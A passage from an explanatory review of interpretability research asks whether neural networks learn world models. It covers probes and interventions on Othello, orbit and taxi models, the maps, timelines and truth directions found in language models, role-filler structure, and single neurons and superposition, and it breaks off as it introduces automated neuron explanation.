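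Several of the later studies reused networks that had already been trained. Nanda and colleagues and Garg used the weights that Li and colleagues had released. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) also used an existing model, and reports an accuracy of 0.994 for the relative probe on 1,000 held-out games. These studies confirm the measurements, but new training runs are better evidence that other networks learn the same thing. *MetaOthello* and *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) both used new runs and fitted linear probes to the activations.

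*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a six-layer network normally and a "myopic" version, in which training adjusted the computation at each move only to improve the prediction at that move, not later ones. The myopic network had a much weaker representation of the board. This suggests that networks represent the board partly because it helps with later predictions. But the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, which could itself explain its weaker representation.

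Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on lists of Othello moves. When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. When the models had to produce two moves at a time, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of looking ahead. But two ordinary predictions in a row should include an error less than 0.2% of the time, so something else about the test may have made it harder.

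Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the activations of different models and found similarities of 69% to 97%, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This is hard to accept, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time on random games. The maps also compare the models only with one another, not with the true board, and two models could be similar because they preserve the same list of moves or have learned the same local rules. Yuan and Søgaard do show that very different models can learn to predict legal moves, but the interventions remain the better evidence that a network uses a board to do so. Those interventions all concern the task the network was trained on. Other researchers, who also studied a model of planetary orbits, have tested whether an Othello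 model relies on the board when it learns a new task.

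## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks that predict well also rely on a world model when they learn a new task from a few examples. Their main case is planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, accurately enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. For a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r, it is

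F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, and it pulls the planet straight towards the star. A network could predict orbits very well by fitting ellipses and never compute this force.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They ignored the pull of the planets on one another, which is tiny. Each training sequence lists the coordinates of the star and planets at intervals of one week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its vocabulary had 7,000 bins for each coordinate, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

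In new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

However, short-range accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the force law. If a planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position after r(t−1) and r(t) would be 2r(t) − r(t−1). The star's pull shifts that position by roughly the acceleration times the square of the interval. For the Earth over one week, the shift is 39.5 × 0.0192², or about 0.0145 units, which is the width of one bin. For Jupiter, it is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Six-month intervals and long forecasts are harder to predict, but a fitted ellipse would be enough for those.

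### Learning to predict forces

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model (trained it further on a new task) to output the force vectors on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the positions, and its predictions for the other positions were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on another 1,000, with two labelled positions from each test system included in the training. To find the law behind the predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

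F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which is practically constant for planets as light as those in the data. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. As a control, Vafa and colleagues used an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

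Probably no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search fits the quirks of each sample and returns a different formula each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network could learn it only from the two labelled positions. This difference does not explain the whole failure, because predictions for our own solar system were still poor when the researchers removed the effect of mass by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula was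 F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least grows with mass and falls with distance.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did little better. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, in a prompt that did not identify the values as forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor.

### The inductive bias probe

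Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. The test starts from a postulated world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. The researchers generate many small data sets whose outputs depend only on the state, and fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each. They then compare the predictions m(x) of these copies on new inputs. For outputs of 0 or 1, there are two scores:

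R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for inputs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for inputs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 and can move between positions 1 and 2. The sequences "stay" and "right, left" end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. There are four ways to label the two positions with 0 or 1. For each labeling, a copy of the network is given the labels of "stay" and "right" and has to predict the labels of the other two sequences.

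| How the network extrapolates | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By the walker's position | 1 | 0.5 |
| By whether the last entry is "stay" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |

Extrapolating by position gives a D-IB of only 0.5 because two of the four labellings give both positions the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. They need both scores because a constant prediction, shown in the last row, respects states perfectly but never distinguishes them.

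Forces and other physical quantities are not 0 or 1, so for orbits the researchers measured how similar two predictions are by

−E[(m(x) − m(x′))²]

averaged over 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The outputs in these data sets were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network extrapolated from this Newtonian state, its similarities would match those of an oracle that receives the state directly. They were far from matching. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

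Vafa and colleagues prefer this test to ordinary probes because probes may be able to decode many descriptions of the state from the same activations. If probes can read both the shape of an ellipse and the force from an orbit model, researchers cannot tell from the scores which one the network uses. This objection does not apply to interventions such as those on Othello-GPT. A probe's result also depends on how the researcher describes the state, as it did in Othello with the labels "mine" and "yours". The inductive bias probe depends only on whether two inputs share a state, which is the same under either description.

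### Walkers and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on Othello and a walker with two to five positions. They used a transformer and four architectures that process a sequence step by step, the older RNN and LSTM and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. After pretraining, the models' top predictions were always legal for the walker and legal at least 99.2% of the time for Othello. The researchers then gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the models on small sets of labelled sequences.

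| Model | Walker, five positions: R-IB | Walker: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The walker scores were high with few positions and fell as the number of positions rose. In Othello, pretraining barely changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, which suggests that learning to predict moves did not help it use the board on a new task.

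In another experiment in the same study, however, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs. It was correct 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without. Pretraining improved accuracy for all five architectures on this task and on two others about where the discs were. The models had evidently learned something useful about the board that R-IB and D-IB do not capture.

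Vafa and colleagues state that models with better scores also transfer better to these tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, but don't give their signs. The correlations with accuracy calculated from their tables are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so models with higher combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from an untrained RNN with a D-IB of 0.990, which has by far the highest combined score and some of the lowest accuracies. The negative correlations don't support the claim, though they are weak evidence because there are so few models.

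To find out what the models use instead of the full state, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. For the walker, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. All five architectures scored lower when the legal moves were the same. A Mamba model fine-tuned to output the board got some squares wrong, but the boards it produced often had exactly the right set of legal moves. They infer that the models group inputs by their legal next moves and often recover only enough of the board to determine those moves.

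Similarity between states could produce the same pattern. In the walker with five positions, only positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves. They are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that represents the position exactly but gives similar predictions for neighbouring positions would also appear to group inputs by legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves may likewise have more discs in common than boards with different ones. The Othello test was also narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 ten-move openings that lead to the same board.

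### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Some of the same researchers had already tested whether generative models learn a street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, constructed routes between them in three ways, and trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the routes. The models could plan routes, but the street maps the researchers reconstructed from their output looked little like the real one.

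This study examined the models' output without fine-tuning them, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the incoherent map. The design of the network and the test may explain some of the incoherence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of the 12 in the smaller of the original models. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while making the layers wider hardly helped. The 2025 study also chose start and end points that required no longer planning than the training routes, because a model that fails to plan a long route might otherwise seem to have an incoherent map.

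### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network has learned

The orbit result could mean either that the network never represented the force, or that it did and fine-tuning failed to use it. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that failure on a behavioural test is not enough to rule out a robust world model, and that researchers must also examine the network's internals or give a reason to think the test brings out everything the network can do.

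In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replicated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to predict force from the network's activations before fine-tuning. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had drastically changed the activations of the deeper layers. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, and conclude that fine-tuning erased physics the network had learned.

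Their probe result is weaker evidence for Newton's law than it appears. Force is not a linear function of position, so a linear probe on the raw inputs sets a low floor. Accurate prediction also makes the force easy to decode, because a planet's acceleration is approximately

(r(t+1) − 2r(t) + r(t−1)) / Δt²

where Δt is the interval. If a layer represents the last two positions and the predicted next one linearly and precisely enough, a linear probe can compute the acceleration even if the network predicted the position by continuing an ellipse. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer by its results on the test sets, and they did not intervene to see whether the network uses what the probe reads. The evidence of erasure is limited too. Among the most altered units, the best correlation of any single unit with speed or distance fell by only about 0.15, so much of the information probably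 remained.

They do show that fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have represented more than it did. In simulated supernova explosions, where all their models predicted poorly, probes on the original activations achieved correlations of about 0.2 at most. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the new task from its labels. Success or failure after fine-tuning therefore does not show what the network represented before. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about learning is more secure. Even if the force was decodable, its presence did not enable the network to learn forces from a few examples.

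### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Kepler to Newton* that the coordinate bins caused part of the problem. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that the network needs a more accurate representation of the coordinates to compute distances, and therefore forces. But these vectors are only the network's input, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must represent positions more precisely.

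Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed star of constant mass. They added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for ellipse parameters | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
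| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the longer history Keplerian and the one given only two positions Newtonian. The Newtonian result is expected, because that network must compute the acceleration to predict the third position. The Keplerian result is more informative. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone does little to favor networks that represent forces. This would explain the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, although Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes and did not test which quantities the networks use.

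In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), newly trained orbit models had similar difficulty with forces. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.337, where 1 is a perfect match. The best variant reached 0.544. It used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that linked each body's movement to changes in its representation. Both figures come from a single pretraining run per variant. Christou and colleagues repeated the force test over five runs with a model trained to predict angular momentum as well as positions, and the results were mixed.

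## Language models: places, dates and truth read from activations

Othello games and simulated orbits follow fixed rules, so researchers could compute exactly what a network ought to represent. Ordinary text doesn't, but it mentions many real places, people and events, so a language model trained to predict it might come to represent facts about the world.

### Maps and timelines

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compiled six lists of names, ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word). These are the R² scores on names held back from the fitting, about 60% of the way through the layers:

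| Names | Number | Probe predicts | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
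| Newspaper headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.015 higher than linear ones on the 70B model. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered scores considerably.

A probe can score well at predicting where places are even if the network has no internal map. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each country. A probe for latitude could give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Kenya" a weight of 0, the approximate latitudes of the two countries, and so place every French town at the latitude of central France. The countries' latitudes would then come from the labels used to fit the probe.

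Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time, fitted the probe to the rest and tested it on the missing country. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of all predictions that fell closer to the true location, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a random one. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe generally placed a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at the right distance. Leaving out whole boroughs of New York City raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. Leaving out whole centuries of historical figures barely changed it (0.115 and 0.119).

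They consider the result for countries weak evidence of a map, because the network could also have directions for larger regions that cross borders. A direction for "in Western Europe" would help to place France even if the probe had not been trained on any French towns. The timeline of historical figures passes the test much more convincingly.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested the probes on kinds of names left out of training. When they left out one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, the 70B model's error on worldwide places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books, it rose by about 70%, from 0.159 to 0.271.

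### What a name gives away

Place names contain clues to location. Many Polish town names end in "-ów" and many American ones in "-ville". About a quarter of the names in the worldwide list came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activations at the word "Iowa", although that word was still part of the input.

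Garg measured how much such clues reveal by predicting the coordinates from counts of letter sequences two to four characters long. This floor has an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. With the ceiling set to 1, the 70B model's probe for the whole world recovers

(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

of the headroom. Across both lists and all model sizes, the share is between 63% and 77%. The network evidently adds a good deal to what the letters reveal, although less than a bare score of 0.9 suggests.

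For New York City, the floor set by letter counts is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The 7B model's score of 0.22 is below that interval, and the 70B model's 0.36 is inside it. Garg suggests borough names and numbers in the place names as likely clues to location. Since letter counts do about as well as the 70B model, its relatively good score does not support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that it might be starting to form detailed maps of individual cities.

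### True and false statements

Researchers had trained probes to detect whether a language model's input was true, but some failed on statements containing "not". Those probes had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth in their training examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote sets of simple statements to separate truth from things that correlate with it. One set paired cities with countries, another gave English translations of Spanish words, and others compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The city and translation sets also had negated versions.

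To decide which activations to read, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. The replacements that most changed the answer were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the very end of the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark had similarly found that the date of a headline was easier to read from activations at a full stop added after it. The network seems to gather information about a sentence at the full stop that follows it.

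The simplest of their probes uses the direction from the average activation of the false statements to that of the true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Garg's floor for truth is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words and letter sequences of each statement. Within most of the sets, this is near the 50% expected from guessing, but on the number comparisons it is 97% to 99%. A number beginning with "ninety" is larger than almost any other in the set, so a classifier can judge most comparisons by adding up a weight for each number word in each position. A probe trained and tested on these comparisons therefore shows little about truth.

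Transfer between sets is much better evidence because the wording of one set doesn't help with another. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97, which is 94% of the possible improvement over the classifier. For probes trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the baseline was 0.50 and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

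The probes might still have been detecting how probable a statement is as text, since true sentences are often more common than false ones. Among the plain translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that the 70B model gave the statement. Among negated translations, the correlation was −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on text with no factual content, half of it ending in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. This probe could tell true from false among the plain translations, but it did worse than chance on sets where true statements were less probable than false ones. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than the probability of the text.

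The result also depends on the size of the model. In the 13B model, true and false statements using "larger than" separated in the opposite direction from those using "smaller than", while in the 70B model both sets separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent narrower properties, such as how closely two words are associated. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because all the statements they used are uncontroversial. Distinguishing the two would require statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right.

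### What users reveal about themselves

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and others, 2024) reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg's classifier, which used only the text of the conversations, scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and the probes' published scores all lie within the classifier's 95% interval. The classifier did equally well with only the user's side of the conversation.

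The main problem is that a language model played the users and wrote their lines to reveal the attribute, so the activations could add almost nothing to the text. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues were specific to one model's writing. Because the text alone predicts the attribute so well, we cannot tell from these scores whether the network represents its user. Conversations in which real users never mention their age or education would be a better test.

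### Maps from word counts

Garg's baseline for places accounts for the letters in a name, but a language model also learns from how people use the name. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that estimated the positions of cities from how often their names occur together. Researchers also did this for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. These studies generally covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

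Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such maps mathematically. They start with word embedding models, which learn one vector per word purely from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ what it would be if they were unrelated. The quantity that matters is

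Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times as often, and −1 when they occur together a third as often. With enough dimensions, and under some technical conditions, the dot product of the two words' vectors equals M.

Suppose that the name of each season has an M of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors

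spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1)

have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the year. Nothing in the calculation refers to the calendar. It needs only a symmetry, namely that M depends on how far apart two seasons are and not on which seasons they are.

Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the principal components of the vectors are waves when the words are evenly spaced and have this symmetry. The slowest waves usually have the largest amplitude. The twelve months form a circle with small ripples from the faster waves. Years of history form an open curve, because the last year does not join the first. For the American states, the researchers assumed that M depends only on the distance between two states, and computed patterns that vary slowly across the map. They found similar patterns in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia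 and in the activations of large language models.

The derivation also explains why linear probes work well. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a quantity that changes linearly, such as latitude or year, and adding higher-frequency waves makes the approximation more accurate. The derivation may help explain the hold-out results too. If the map consists of waves, a sum fitted to the other countries may give the wrong values for the one left out.

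*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted. The resulting geometry also appears in ChordBERT, a network trained on chord sequences.

The representation of truth may have a related origin. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activations. This improved its predictions, because one false statement made further false statements more likely. Ravfogel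 and colleagues also report experiments with pretrained language models that support this explanation.

Gurnee and Tegmark present their maps as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". The derivation weakens this argument, because if counts of word pairs are enough to produce a map, finding one cannot show that the network has learned more than those counts. The partly randomised network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also weakens the argument, since a probe could roughly locate places from trained word vectors alone.

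Yet representations that come from word statistics can still model the world. Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They explain this by treating the time of year as a hidden variable that affects a large part of the vocabulary, so deleting a few entries hardly changes the result. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Because seasons affect what people write, vectors derived entirely from word counts can represent the time of year.

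Co-occurrence explains how a map can arise, while a claim about a world model usually also concerns what the network does with the map. A word embedding, for example, contains a map but does no computation with it. The two accounts could also lead to different predictions where co-occurrence doesn't match distance. People mention London and New York together far more often than their distance would suggest, so a map based only on word pairs should place them too close together. If a large language model's map corrects such errors, the network must have used more than pair counts.

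### Changing places, dates and truth values

To find out whether the network uses these representations, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activation of one neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed this activation at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried.

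Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts in which each change most harmed the model's predictions. Without one of the location neurons, the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its previous probability in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Removing another neuron did the most harm to predictions of the codes for tropical climates. These neurons clearly affect predictions about places, but a neuron that represented "European" or "tropical" rather than coordinates would have the same effects. A more direct test of the map would have been to move a place along the latitude or longitude direction and see whether the model then gave it different neighbours, but they did not do this.

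Marks and Tegmark did carry out a test of this kind for truth. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement, added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, and measured the difference D between the probabilities of the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE". The effect is

(D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises D for a false statement to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model's confidence in the false statement is as high as in a true one.

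In the 13B model, adding a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations to the activations for false translations had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations for true ones had an effect of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified translations about equally well. An accurate probe can therefore miss much of what the network uses.

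The direction that separates likely from unlikely text was more effective than expected, at 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because the true translations were also the probable ones. The result is therefore less specific to truth than the largest effects suggest. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where true statements are less probable than false ones, would help to separate truth from probability.

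### Editing one part of an expression

Adding one direction per concept cannot represent everything in a sentence. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of three word vectors, "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether language models solve this problem by combining each item with its position. They call the item a filler and the position a role. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an activation vector by

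W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. As a minimal example, let the fillers be the numbers 4 and 7 themselves, and the roles "first" (1, 0) and "second" (0, 1). Then 4 − 7 becomes (4, 0) + (0, 7) = (4, 7), while 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4). W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's own activations.

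McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. In every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input with the approximations. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

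The formula also predicts how to edit the model's representation of an expression. The model normally answers −14 to −2 + 3 × −4. The researchers subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, and the answer became −34, which is correct for −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

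Edits that moved an item to a new role are stronger evidence for roles than edits that replaced an item, such as swapping 3 for 8. Replacing an item generally worked almost as well when the researchers changed the activations only at that item's own position as when they changed them everywhere, so such an edit may do little more than make one input token look like another. Edits that moved an item to a new role worked much less well when restricted to one position. In one, the researchers moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model transformed the sentence as if the economists had been polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this succeeded 98% of the time. In another experiment, edits that respected the order of the words but not the grammar of the sentence mostly failed.

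The researchers chose the roles, and a good fit does not show that the network uses exactly those roles. A more detailed scheme than the network needs could fit equally well. But more roles do not guarantee a better fit. In small networks trained to rearrange letters, a scheme with 729 roles based on the neighbouring letters fit worse than one with 21 roles based on position.

A network might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting the approximation. If the combinations were unrelated, the approximation would have no basis for placing the withheld letters, and with three of them it would be right at most one time in six. The approximations did much better than this for almost all the letter networks and for the activations at full stops in large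 language models.

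## Single neurons: from a sentiment neuron to GPT-2 XL

A probe combines the activations of many neurons, so a good score reveals little about any one of them. If single neurons had meanings, researchers could study a language model neuron by neuron, as Bau and colleagues did with the tree and door units of GANs. The discovery of a sentiment neuron in 2017 made this look possible.

### A neuron for sentiment

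In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character. A recurrent network reads text step by step and keeps a running memory. This network's memory had 4,096 units, and one of them tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data had no sentiment labels.

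A threshold on this one unit separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.9%. The score is not very impressive, because a classifier that counted words and short phrases had already reached 91.9% on the same reviews. It is more surprising that training without labels concentrated information about sentiment in a single unit.

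The researchers then fixed the unit's value while the network generated new reviews. The network produced praise when the value was positive and complaints when it was negative. The evidence is only a set of sample reviews, but it shows that the unit affects the output.

The network's knowledge was fairly specific to reviews. With all its units, it improved on the best earlier results for short film reviews and product reviews. The product reviews almost certainly overlapped with its training text. On two other tasks, telling subjective from objective sentences and judging the polarity of opinions, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever found no noticeable advantage over other methods that learn without labels.

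### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Few neurons in later language models were as easy to interpret as the sentiment neuron. Some respond to one kind of input, such as French text, but many others respond to several apparently unrelated kinds and are called polysemantic. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

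A (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87), C (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their projections onto the three directions are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a later layer that treats negative values as zero recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the projections are 0.5 for A and B and −1 for C. The later layer still detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations add up to (0, 0), and the later layer detects none of them.

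The amount of interference therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is independently present 1% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. Most topics are rare in text, so a language model could store many more features than it has neurons, and they would rarely interfere with each other. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes such a network as simulating a larger one, with interference that increases with the number of simulated neurons.

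The first neuron in this example changes with all three features. However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. With only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons still respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. The same kind of rotation mixes size and brightness in a variational autoencoder. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also treats superposition and polysemanticity as separate ideas.

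### A meaning that changes with the text

A neuron can also look simpler than it is. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT and looked for a common theme. They often found one, but the theme for the same neuron could be quite different on another data set. The same was true of combinations of neurons.

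Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the mistake partly to the data. A collection of questions or encyclopedia articles covers only a narrow slice of English, and the sentences in it that most activate a neuron may resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with how the neuron behaves on other text. The label on Bau and colleagues' "sofa" unit, which turned out to respond mostly to ceilings, was a similar mistake, based on too few pictures. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any proposed meaning on several data sets.

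### Explaining every neuron with GPT-4

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons, or 307,200 in all, far too many for people to study by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*:

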